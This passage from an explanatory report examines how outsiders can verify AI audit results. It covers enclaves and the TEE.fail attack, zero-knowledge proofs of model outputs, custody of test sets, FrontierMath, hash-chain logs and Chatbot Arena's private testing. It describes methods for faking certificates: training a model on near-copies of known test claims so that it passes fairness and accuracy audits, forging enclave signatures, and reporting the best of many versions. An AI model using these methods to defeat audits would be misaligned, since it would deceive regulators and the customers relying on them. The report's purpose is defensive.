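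Someone worried about deliberate cheating would want a different arrangement. The auditor could verify the chip's signature or choose another organisation to do it, and Google could change its process so that outsiders could reproduce the builds. The test could also run in a cloud that belongs to neither side. The 2024 pilot ran in Microsoft's cloud, but the only model at risk was GPT-2, which was already public. A developer with valuable weights will probably be more reluctant to send them to a competitor's data centre. Using Google's cloud avoided this problem for Google but left AVERI and the Singapore institute with most of the risk.

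Whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off. An insurer hosting it could not see the answers, but it might learn that a test was going badly, for example because the auditor began asking about a particular kind of claim. It could then stop the test, blame a technical fault, and start again with a different model. Registering each test in advance would at least show that a test had begun and never finished.

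### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on the newest enclaves from Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek reported that two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked only on machines with an older type of memory. All three require physical access to the machine. Companies that own their servers have that access, including cloud companies that rent servers to customers.

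TEE.fail undermines both guarantees an enclave offers. An attacker can extract secrets from the enclave, which could include the auditor's prompts or the developer's model, and can forge the signed messages that are supposed to show what it is running. A June 2026 forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, says that a message the researchers forged with nonsensical measurements still passed at Intel's highest level of trust. The researchers also showed that their attack defeats the attestation of Nvidia's protected GPUs, which depend on the processors next to them.

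A signed score from the insurer might therefore be worthless. If the insurer ran the enclave in its own server room and obtained the signing key, it could sign a gap of 3.3 points for a model that had never taken the test. The signature would be valid, and an auditor who carried out all three of Bicakci's checks would find nothing wrong. The 2026 report on the Gemini pilot, which used an Intel processor of the kind that TEE.fail affects, acknowledges that if a chip's secrets ever leak, "the root of trust is broken".

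The manufacturers do not plan to fix the problem. Intel (2025) said that TEE.fail did not change its position that its products do not protect against physical attacks of this type. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD took the same position and said it had no plans for countermeasures. It added that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside research. The researchers suggested software changes to reduce the risk, but these are likely to be expensive. According to the forum post, an update to Intel's existing chips cannot repair the part responsible.

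The manufacturers' position makes sense for most of their customers. A hospital that rents a server mainly wants protection from other customers and from cloud staff who might look at its data remotely. It can rely on the data centre's locks and guards to keep everyone else away from the machine. An auditor can't rely on them if the company under suspicion controls the building.

Some attacks do not require anyone to touch the machine. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied what a cloud company can still observe about a program protected by Intel's TDX, the technology used in the Gemini pilot. TDX encrypts the program's memory, but the program still shares hardware with the cloud company's own software. Such observation threatens the secrecy of the test or the model, but it does not by itself let anyone forge a score.

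Whether an enclave is good enough depends on who might cheat and where the machine is. If the machine is in a data centre whose owner has no stake in the result, an insurer would have to break in or bribe someone to carry out a physical attack, which is far harder than editing a spreadsheet. If the machine is in the insurer's own building, the signature is good evidence against mistakes and casual dishonesty, such as testing the wrong version of a model, but not against a determined cheat.

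Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that readers can decide which signature to trust. If the insurer's model got the same score on three makers' chips, a cheat would have had to defeat all three to fake it. But each additional enclave increases the risk of theft, because it holds another copy of the model and the test set, and a thief has to defeat only one enclave to steal both. A mathematical proof would need no trusted chip, though Bicakci considers the computing prohibitive for large language models.

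## The case for mathematical proof

Anyone who extracts the signing key from an enclave's chip can attach a genuine signature to a false score. A cryptographic proof has no such key to steal. The company runs its model and computes a proof of the result, a separate file that anyone can check with public software on an ordinary computer. A false result fails the check even if the company owns all the infrastructure. The person checking doesn't need access to the model or have to trust the auditor, and can run the check years later.

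### What a proof guarantees

In cryptographic terms, the company is the prover and whoever checks the proof is the verifier. A useful proof system has three properties. Completeness means an honest prover with a true statement can always produce a proof that passes. Soundness means a prover has only a negligible chance of getting a proof of a false statement accepted. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

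Audits need a stronger form of soundness, in which passing the check also shows that the prover holds the hidden data. An insurer, for example, has to prove that the model it has committed to has a small approval gap. Proving only that some model with a small gap exists would be useless, because a model that approves every claim has no gap.

To build a proof, the prover first turns the calculation into equations. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a grid that holds the numbers in the calculation, with rules that the cells must obey. To show that 17 ÷ 5 rounds to 3, for example, the prover supplies a remainder r such that 2 × 17 + 5 = 2 × 5 × 3 + r. Here r is 9, and the rules require it to be at least 0 and less than 10. Claiming 4 would make r −1, and claiming 2 would make it 19, so both would fail.

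The prover then encodes the grid as polynomials and commits to them, and the verifier checks their values at random points. Two different polynomials can agree at only a few points, so the check almost always catches even one wrong cell, and the verifier doesn't have to repeat the calculation. Solberg (2026) puts the soundness error of *Sable*, a recent system for proving language models' answers, at 2^−103, or about 1 in 10^31.

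### Proving the insurer's approval gap

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, use an insurer that approves or refuses claims as their running example. Applied to the declaration about approval rates, the procedure would be:

1. The insurer publishes a commitment to its model, made from the weights and a secret random number.
2. The auditor supplies 400 test claims, 200 from each group. The insurer runs its model on them and proves that the committed model's approval rates differ by no more than 5 points.
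3. Whenever the insurer decides a real claim, it gives the customer the decision and a proof that the committed model produced it from that claim.

The second step needs little arithmetic beyond running the model. With 200 claims in each group, 5 percentage points is 10 claims, so the proof has to show that the two approval counts differ by at most 10. A model that approved 160 and 148 would fail because the counts differ by 12. The insurer can't alter any answers, because they must come from the committed model. The auditor learns only that the model passed.

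The third step works only if every decision comes with a proof. If the insurer supplied proofs only on request, it could decide claims with a cheaper model, then run the committed model for any customer who asked. The proof would be valid whenever the two models agreed, even though the insurer had not used the committed model to make the original decision. If they disagreed, the insurer could not produce a proof, so the rules would have to treat a missing proof as a breach.

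### ZKAudit

Some claims are about how a company trained its model, such as that it used no copyrighted pictures. In 2024, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues published ZKAudit, which covers both training and later audits. In the first stage, the company commits to each training example and publishes the commitments. A public source of random numbers then sets the order in which training uses the examples, so that a dishonest trainer can't plant hidden behaviour by choosing the order. The company proves that it carried out each training step correctly and publishes the proofs with a commitment to the final weights.

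In the second stage, a user sends an audit function, which can be any calculation on the training data and weights. The company runs it and publishes the answer with a proof.

The researchers tried this on small image classifiers and a film recommender. One training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds to prove, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. A step on a single film rating took 3 to 24 seconds. Checking either proof took about a hundredth of a second or less.

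The proofs work with whole numbers, so the system multiplies every quantity by a scale factor and rounds it. Coarse rounding can erase the tiny weight changes made during training. With the finest rounding, the image classifiers came within 0.7 percentage points of the accuracy of ordinary training.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated the cost of proving a whole training run from cloud prices. It could be as little as $282 for a model within 1% of ordinary accuracy. They also priced several audits:

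| Audit | Cost |
|---|---|
| Is the recommender suppressing a film? (rank to within 5 points) | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 point | $10.59 |
| Does the training set contain a copyrighted picture? | $108 |
| How would recommendations change if the inputs or settings had been different? | $8,456 |

The last audit is expensive because it involves training the model twice. The $108 figure is also their price for a check of demographic disparity, the closest of these audits to the insurer's problem. But they measured it on 1,020 photographs of flowers, which include no demographic data, reasoning that the two audits require the same amount of proving. The figure is therefore a price for the computing, about 10 cents a picture, and is little evidence of how well such an audit would find discrimination.

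ZKAudit keeps the weights and data secret but reveals the model's architecture, meaning the number and types of its layers. The list of commitments also reveals the number of training examples. An audit function's output can reveal much more. A function that returned the entire training set would be technically valid, so companies would want to approve each function before running it.

The proofs also cannot show that the training data is genuine or complete. An insurer could commit to a claims file that lacked 600 refusals and still prove everything else correctly. To audit Twitter's recommendations, the researchers say, an auditor would need further proofs that the data came from Twitter's database and that the company had prepared it properly.

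### What proofs of language models cost

Language models are far larger than anything in ZKAudit. *DiFR* (2025) cites zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 986 seconds to commit to a model with 13 billion weights and another 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. A general-purpose system in 2025 needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion weights. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) handled the much smaller GPT-2, and Solberg reports that this took about 22 seconds.

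The figures improved sharply in 2026. Solberg's Sable proves a complete reply from a model with 32 billion weights on one graphics processor. Anthropic's FlashProve handles a version of Meta's Llama 4 with 401 billion weights, about 16 billion of them used for each token. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method, reports FlashProve's time for a single proof.

| System | Model | Time to produce the proof | Hides the weights? |
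|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2, 13 billion weights | 803 s for one pass | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | about 22 s | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4, 401 billion weights | 58.8 s for one token after a 1,024-token prompt | Yes |

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and reports proving times of roughly 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. These times come from different machines and cover different amounts of work, so they are more useful for showing the trend than for ranking the systems. For the two systems with a reported slowdown, it is between about 10 and 1,000 times the original computation.

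A Sable proof for a request of 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents, and producing it takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it proves. The proof fills 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. It covers every word of the reply, where the reply stops and any random choices the model made. But Sable proofs are not zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them entirely. An insurer that made 20,000 decisions a year and proved each one would reveal all its model's weights before the year ended. Sable is therefore suitable for models whose weights are already public.

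FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only the next token. That is at most one word of a chatbot's reply, but it could be the insurer's whole decision if the model reads a claim and answers "approve" or "refuse" without first writing out its reasoning. At 58.8 seconds each, proofs for 400 test claims would take about six and a half hours on one Nvidia H100. Solberg reports a much higher speed for batches of 24, which works out at about nine seconds per proof, or an hour for the whole test. Proving a year's 20,000 decisions would take one H100 about two days in batches, or two weeks one at a time. Bicakci's view that proofs are prohibitive for large language models no longer holds for decisions this short.

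Proving every message from a popular chatbot would still be hard for any company. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time per processor at 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary server takes to read the same prompt. As of late 2026, if the volume is modest, a company can practically prove full replies from an open model of about 30 billion weights, or single-token decisions from a secret model of about 400 billion.

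Proofs of training are further behind. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers language models with up to 13 billion weights, but it takes 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a challenge of only 512 tokens. Companies train such models on billions or trillions of tokens.

### The model that the proof describes

Companies normally run language models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds intermediate results, so the output can depend on the order in which the processor adds the numbers. A proof needs exactly one right answer, so Sable and FlashProve both replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version's preferred next token differed from the original's 13.7% of the time on a standard set of texts, although its score on a general-knowledge exam fell by only 1.4 points, to 81.8%.

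The company has to serve this version to its customers, or the proof will describe a different model from the one they use. If the insurer kept the original for real claims, the two versions would sometimes give different results, and Song points out that an honest company could not then produce a proof.

Song proposes leaving the ordinary model in place and proving only randomly chosen pieces of its calculation, each to within a rounding tolerance. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong and the proof covers k random pieces, the chance of catching it is

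1 − (1 − σ)^k

Checking ten pieces would give a 99.9% chance of catching a company that faked half the work. Song's default is 315 pieces, which keeps the odds overwhelming even if the company can make a vast number of attempts. That guarantee covers only companies that fake at least half the work. Lowering the threshold to a tenth takes 2,073 pieces.

Sampling makes it possible to apply proofs to larger models and to check them faster. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves selected layers of a model with 70 billion weights, though the result comes from a single run. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), checking a sampled proof took about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM.

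A small sample is enough to expose a company that secretly uses a cheaper model, because nearly every piece will be wrong. Sampling is less useful against an insurer that runs the right model and then changes the verdict, because the word that refuses a claim may be one token among hundreds in a long reply. Song excludes such small changes from the guarantee.

### A valid proof of a misleading result

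In July 2026, Luck and colleagues showed that a company can follow every step of a proof system correctly and still obtain a certificate for a bad model. To do this, the company must know the test cases before it commits to the model.

Suppose the auditor will certify any model that decides at least 95% of the test claims correctly, and the insurer wants to refuse almost everyone. The insurer builds its own training file containing every test claim with its correct answer, then adds near-copies of each claim with one detail slightly higher or lower, all labeled "refuse". If a $3,000 claim for water damage deserves approval, the file contains that claim labeled "approve" and claims for $2,999 and $3,001 labeled "refuse".

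The insurer then trains a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no thresholds. Training follows the standard method and continues until the tree fits every example. Luck and colleagues prove that such a tree approves a claim only if all its details are very close to those of one of the test claims. The tree decides every test claim correctly but refuses almost all other claims. The insurer can still prove that it trained the tree properly, that the tree passed the test and that the same tree decides customers' claims.

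The researchers tried variations of this attack on six public datasets covering subjects such as employment, credit and reoffending. They usually gave the simulated auditor 1,000 test cases and held back 30% of each dataset to test the model on fresh cases. In one attack, a model scored over 99% on the auditor's cases but under 30%, worse than random guessing, on fresh cases from the same source.

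Fairness was just as easy to fake. The attacker gave the test cases random answers, so that men and women did equally well, and taught the model to decide all other cases by sex. On three datasets, the gap between men and women was close to zero in the audit and close to 100 points on fresh cases. The accuracy and fairness attacks also worked when the attacker knew only a small part of the test set.

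Luck and colleagues prove that the company can hide the doctored training file from an auditor who uses Welch's t-test, a common way to check whether the file resembles the test data. The company does this by adding enough extra copies of the test cases to bring the averages into line. Their proofs cover decision trees, and they have only preliminary evidence that the attack works on neural networks, the type of model behind chatbots.

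Luck and colleagues examined nine published proof schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, three of them clearly so. The other three do not specify when the company sees the test data but suggest using public datasets, which would expose them to the attack. They stress that the cryptography in these schemes is sound. It proves a score on one set of cases, but readers take that score as evidence about all other cases.

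One of the clearly vulnerable schemes certifies differential privacy, a training method that adds noise so that no single record has much effect on the model. An attacker can attack the scheme without seeing any test data, by putting many copies of one person's record into the training file. Noise that would have hidden one copy is too weak to hide them all, but the proof that the company followed the training method is still valid.

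### Committing before the test

The fix is for the company to commit to its model before the auditor chooses the test cases. The auditor then draws the cases at random from the same source as those the model will handle in use and sends them to the company, which proves its score on them.

This order makes it possible to draw a conclusion about customers from a test. Let t be the highest error rate the auditor wants to allow and δ a margin for chance. The auditor passes any model that gets no more than t + δ of the n test cases wrong. Now take a bad model, with a true error rate above t + 2δ. It can pass only if the sample flatters it by more than δ. Because the company fixed the model before the draw, each test case is an independent trial, and a standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the chance of so lucky a sample to

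2e^(−2nδ²)

The same limit applies to the chance that a good model, with an error rate of t or less, fails through bad luck. If the company could choose its model after seeing the sample, the limit would no longer apply, because the company could look for a model that performs better on that sample than it does in general.

With 10,000 test cases and a margin of two points, the chance of either mistake is at most 0.07%. An auditor who allows a 5% error rate would pass a model that got up to 7% of the test cases wrong, and could be almost certain that its true error rate was no higher than 9%. Halving the margin to one point takes four times as many cases.

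The insurer's declaration needs a larger sample, because chance affects both groups' approval rates. The corresponding limit is 2e^(−mδ²), where m is the number of claims in each group. A two-point margin at the same level of certainty takes 20,000 fresh claims from each group, or two years of the insurer's business. A flawless proof about 400 claims is subject to the same chance error as any other test of that size. Proving 40,000 decisions at FlashProve's batch speed would take about four days on one H100, so the insurer would find it easier to get the computing than the claims.

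The auditor also can't use the same claims twice. To produce the proof, the company has to run its model on them, so it sees them all and could train its next model to pass. Luck and colleagues suggest that auditors collect fresh cases for every audit, use further cryptography to hide the cases during the test, or check the model continuously on customers' own requests. In ZKAudit, which was not among the nine schemes, users send an audit function after the company has committed to its weights, which is the right order. But that order gives no protection if the function uses a public benchmark that the company has had for years.

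The new order does not prevent the attack on differential privacy, because the company supplies the data that matters in that attack. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record with a digital key, which would expose the copies, but they leave the details to future work.

### Proofs and enclaves compared

| | Enclave | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing time | Under 5% on a GPU, according to Nvidia | 41 to 50 times the original for Sable |
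| Main thing to trust | The chip maker and whoever guards the machine | The mathematics and the checking software |
| Can it hide the model from the auditor? | Yes | Yes, if the proof is zero-knowledge |
| Can it hide the test from the company? | Yes | Not without further cryptography |

Proofs still require some trust. The version of ZKAudit with the shortest proofs relies on a string of numbers that more than 75 participants created together, and they could forge proofs only if all of them had colluded. Sable and FlashProve use hashes instead and need no such setup.

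Mistakes in the equations are more worrying. To save time, provers use arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, where 14 o'clock is the same as 2 o'clock. In Sable the numbers wrap at about two billion. If the equations don't keep every quantity below that limit, a cheat can substitute a wrong number that looks right after wrapping, and the proof will pass. Solberg tested forgeries of this kind and found two that the system would have accepted if certain limits had been looser. For FlashProve, a computer has checked the mathematical argument that the protocol is sound, but the programs that carry it out have only been tested, not proved correct. Still, outsiders can read and test public software, which they can't do with a chip's secret firmware.

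Enclaves still cost less than mathematical proofs for large volumes. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes rerunning random samples of recorded work in isolated facilities and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B" until they mature.

An enclave is also better when the test is valuable, because it keeps the questions hidden and the auditor can reuse them. Proofs are better suited to the insurer's later decisions, where the customer already knows the claim and the insurer controls the machine. An insurer could use an enclave for the audit and proofs afterwards, as long as both used the same whole-number version of the model.

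A company must also commit to its model before seeing the test data when an enclave computes the score. If the test claims leaked before the insurer uploaded its model, the chip would still sign a score of 99% for the doctored decision tree. With either method, someone outside the company has to find test claims that resemble those of real customers and keep them secret until the company can no longer change its model.

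## Who should hold the test data and compute the score

Whoever holds the test data could leak it, train a model on it or stop others from repeating the test. Whoever computes the score can choose, from many defensible methods, the one that gives the result they prefer. Supporters of the five approaches disagree about who should do each job.

### Five places to keep a test set

An auditor and a developer each need information that the other has reason to hide. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call this the problem of mutual privacy. The insurer may not want to reveal exactly which version of its model it is running, but the auditor needs to know this to interpret the result. The auditor wants to hide its test claims, but the insurer may ask to watch the test to make sure nobody copies the model, and would then see the claims.

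Volkswagen knew the official emissions test in enough detail to install software in some of its cars that recognised the test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position. The software weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and runs the system itself.

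| Keeper | Who could leak the questions? | Who could train on them? | Who could repeat the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | They are already public | Any developer | Anyone who can use the model |
| The developer | Its staff | The developer | The developer and anyone it lets in |
| The auditor | Its staff, or the developer after the first test | The developer, if it stores the questions it receives | The auditor |
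| A neutral body | Its staff, or any developer it has tested | Any developer that stores the questions it receives | The body and any auditor it lends them to |
| An enclave | Whoever supplied them, or someone who breaks the chip's protection | Nobody, unless they leak | Both sides, if they agree to supply their files again |

A public test is easiest to check because anyone can rerun it or point out a bad question. But developers train language models on much of the internet, so a model may already have seen the answers.

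If the developer runs the model, the developer receives the auditor's secret questions, and Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an auditor could verify the developer's promise not to store them. For this reason, the creators of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles for AI systems, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set and held back their fully private one.

A neutral body could see both sides' files and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and everyone would have to trust the body. An enclave reduces the need for that trust, as in the 2026 pilot with Google's Gemini model.

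Secrecy also has drawbacks, because outsiders can't judge a test they can't read, and a developer can't help an auditor that won't explain its methods. After an early audit by the organisation now called METR, Anthropic's staff said they could have helped it find more if they had known its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an accreditation body could vouch for auditors, and that developers could help by giving them more access and information. They accept that auditors would then waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knew.

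### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of them, while other models had solved less than 2%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure, according to Fortune (2025). Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

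Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes who owned the benchmark and who could see it. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It also had the solutions, except for 50 problems that Epoch AI was still completing, for which OpenAI would receive only the problem statements. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI could therefore study a test that its competitors could not see.

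Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI said it had not used them to guide the development of o3 at all. Outsiders could not check either statement. A company that keeps a promise not to train on the problems can still use them to choose between versions of a model. The Decoder reported that Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score but told readers that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested o3 on the held-out problems.

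Epoch AI has since compared later OpenAI models on the two groups of problems. The GPT-5.2 Pro figures come from its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and the GPT-5.4 Pro figures from its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where Epoch AI holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, hardest tier | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
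| GPT-5.4 Pro, hardest tier | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, other tiers | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its models should have done better on the problems it held than on the others. On the hardest tier they did worse, and Epoch AI saw no evidence of overfitting. On the other tiers GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points better, but that difference has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the result is consistent with no advantage or with an advantage of 20 points. The comparison would be even weaker if one group of problems were harder than the other.

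The benchmark also contained many mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The corrections raised models' scores but left their rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Only twelve problems are public, so few outsiders could have found the mistakes sooner. Whoever keeps test questions secret therefore needs independent experts to review them in confidence.

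### Records of what the system did

An auditor can write its own test questions, but only the insurer can record its decisions as it makes them. If nobody else has a copy, the insurer can edit or delete an entry at any time. If it sends each entry to the regulator immediately, the regulator can spot later changes by comparing the two copies, but then has to store and protect every customer's file.

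A hash chain lets the insurer keep the files and send the regulator only fingerprints:

1. The insurer's software computes a hash of the first claim record.
2. For each later record, it computes a hash of the record together with the previous hash.
3. At the end of each day, the insurer sends the latest hash to the regulator.

In symbols, if H is the hash function, the hash of record n is

hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

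If the insurer later changes record 500, that record's hash changes, and so does every hash after it. The recomputed chain no longer ends in the value that the regulator holds. Without an outside copy of that value, the insurer could change the record and recompute the chain without leaving a trace. Even with that copy, the insurer can still change anything it has logged since it last sent a hash, which is up to a day of records if it sends one daily.

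Like any commitment, a hash chain does not reveal events the insurer never logged. If the software omits 600 of group B's refusals from the log, the chain covers the other 19,400 claims and every hash still matches.

Claimants can supply the missing evidence. Of group B's 2,600 refusals, 23% are missing from the log, so an auditor who collected ten of that group's refusal letters at random would have a 93% chance of finding at least one missing claim. The letters need not be representative, because a single missing claim proves that the log is incomplete. If the insurer also had to give each claimant a numbered receipt with the latest hash, claimants could check that the insurer was showing them and the regulator the same log.

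Test records can have similar gaps. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union, recommends in *Best Practice* that outside evaluators keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, the model version, the test code and every setting. It also recommends labelling each run as debugging, development or final. If somebody logged every run, a reader could use those labels to see that a published result came from, for example, the tenth attempt.

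### Moving personal data

To compare approval rates across groups, someone has to know or estimate each claimant's group. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids the use of data about ethnic origin or health unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. It also restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area unless the destination protects data adequately or the sender arranges safeguards, such as approved contract terms. These limits still apply after names are removed if someone could work out who the people are. Bucknall and colleagues warn that such rules could obstruct even a private transfer of training data to an evaluator.

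The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when other data is not enough. One condition is that no other party may receive or see the data. A company relying on that exception might be able to run a fairness test itself but not share the records with its auditor.

The auditor could instead send its program to the insurer, which would run it on its own servers and return four numbers: the claims and approvals in each group. Less personal data would leave the insurer, but the auditor would have to trust that the insurer had run the right program on complete records. An enclave can help show that the right program ran, but not that the records were complete. Totals can also reveal personal information when groups are small. If only one member of group B lives in a village, an approval rate of zero for that group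 in the village would reveal that the person's claim was denied, so the program should withhold results for very small groups.

### Choices that change a score

Two honest testers with the same questions can get different scores from the same model, because the questions leave several choices to the tester.

| Choice | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A model may misunderstand one wording and follow another |
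| Tools | A model that can run code may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong |
| Sampling | Settings for randomness and reasoning time change the answers |
| Judging model | A lenient judge accepts answers that a strict one rejects |
| Exclusions | Dropping refusals or unreadable answers can raise accuracy |
| Aggregation | Counting any success in several tries gives more than the average try |
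| Pass mark | A 5-point gap passes "no more than 5" and fails "less than 5" |

On FrontierMath, Epoch AI lets the model run Python code and use up to a million tokens, and forces it to answer once it has used 660,000. The score also depends on how runs are counted. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 hardest problems (13%) in each of two runs, but not the same six. Counting a problem as solved if either run succeeded gives eight problems (17%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

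Settings may also explain much of the dispute over o3. OpenAI claimed a score of 25%, but the version it released in April 2025 scored around 10% when Epoch AI tested it. *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) gives differences in the test setup or the version of o3 as possible reasons. OpenAI's Mark Chen had said in December that the higher score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did far more computing for each answer. BusinessGhana reported that the released version used less computing. Both scores may therefore be correct, but a customer who relied on OpenAI's figure would have expected two and a half times as many correct answers as Epoch AI got. This is one model on one benchmark, so it does not show how far developers' scores usually differ from outside reruns.

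An outsider's score is not always more accurate than the developer's. Poor prompts or a fault in the service can make a model look weaker than it is, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to investigate large differences from published scores. This is sensible, but an auditor that kept adjusting its test until its score matched the developer's would no longer be providing independent evidence. Developers also don't always want high scores. A developer wants a high score for a sales brochure but may prefer a low one on a test of whether its model can help build weapons, and weak prompts and a short time limit can lower the score.

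Under the network's approach, evaluators write down and approve their experiments before the final test, a practice known as preregistration. They experiment with prompts on a few questions, tune the settings on another 70–80%, and use the remaining 20–30% only once, for the score they report. A developer could help the auditor with the tuning questions without ever seeing the final ones, which would largely address Anthropic's complaint about METR's audit. The drawback is a smaller final test. FrontierMath's 338 problems would leave between 68 and 101 for it, and a score near 50% would have a standard error of 5 or 6 points.

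### Reporting the best of ten

A company can also mislead readers with a score that it calculated correctly. Suppose it has ten versions of a model, each of which would get 70% of all possible questions right. It gives each version a different set of 500 questions. Chance makes the scores vary, with a standard error of about 2 points, and the company publishes only the highest. On average, that score is

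true score + c × standard error

where c depends only on the number of versions.

| Versions tested | c | Expected gain with a standard error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 points |

The company would typically publish about 73% for a model whose true score is 70%. If all ten versions were tested on the same questions, the gain would be smaller, because an unusually hard set would lower every score together. Retesting the winner on new questions removes the expected gain. If the versions differ in quality, the retest also shows how much of the winner's lead was real.

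Selection has more effect in small tests. With 400 test claims, the insurer's approval gap has a standard error of about 4 points. If the insurer tested ten versions, each with a true gap of 8 points, on separate sets of 400 claims, the lowest measured gap would average about 2 points. The insurer could then pass a 5-point limit without altering any answers.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn these votes into scores. The difference between two models' scores determines how often one should beat the other. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

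*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that Arena let some companies test several unreleased versions privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. In March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard. Google had ten between January and March, and academic labs had none.

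To measure the benefit, the researchers first ran a simulation. Their figures are inconsistent. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. Arena objected that the size of the gain depended on how much variation between versions the researchers had assumed. The simulation is therefore good evidence that selection raises scores, but not of how much it raised them on the real leaderboard.

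They then submitted the same model to Arena twice, under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different candidate versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine in between. Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical models overlapped, so the difference was only noise. That is true, but a company that can publish only the higher of its two scores still benefits from the noise.

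The margins were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. With that much noise, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a standard error of about 5 by the same formula. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many votes each version has received when the company chooses one. An 11-point lead means winning only 51.6% of contests, but it can change the order of closely matched models.

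Companies that test more versions also collect more of the public's prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena answered that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts marked by an AI judge, so the result does not show that the model would gain as much with human voters. The experiment still suggests that prompts from the test are useful for training.

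The two sides also disagree about whether Arena disclosed its policy on private testing. Singh and colleagues say it did not, and that the policy favoured a few companies. Arena says it published the policy in March 2024 and let any developer take part, capacity permitting. But it also promised to state "explicitly" in future that developers could test several versions, so the earlier policy may not have made this clear. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025.

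Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently, limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time, and adopt fairer rules for choosing which models to show and remove. Arena adopted some of these proposals. In May 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* introduced a public list of retired models. Under the same policy, if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the released model's score was provisional until it had received 2,000 fresh votes. By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, any score based on pre-release votes was preliminary until enough fresh votes arrived. Companies could still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before its test was complete.

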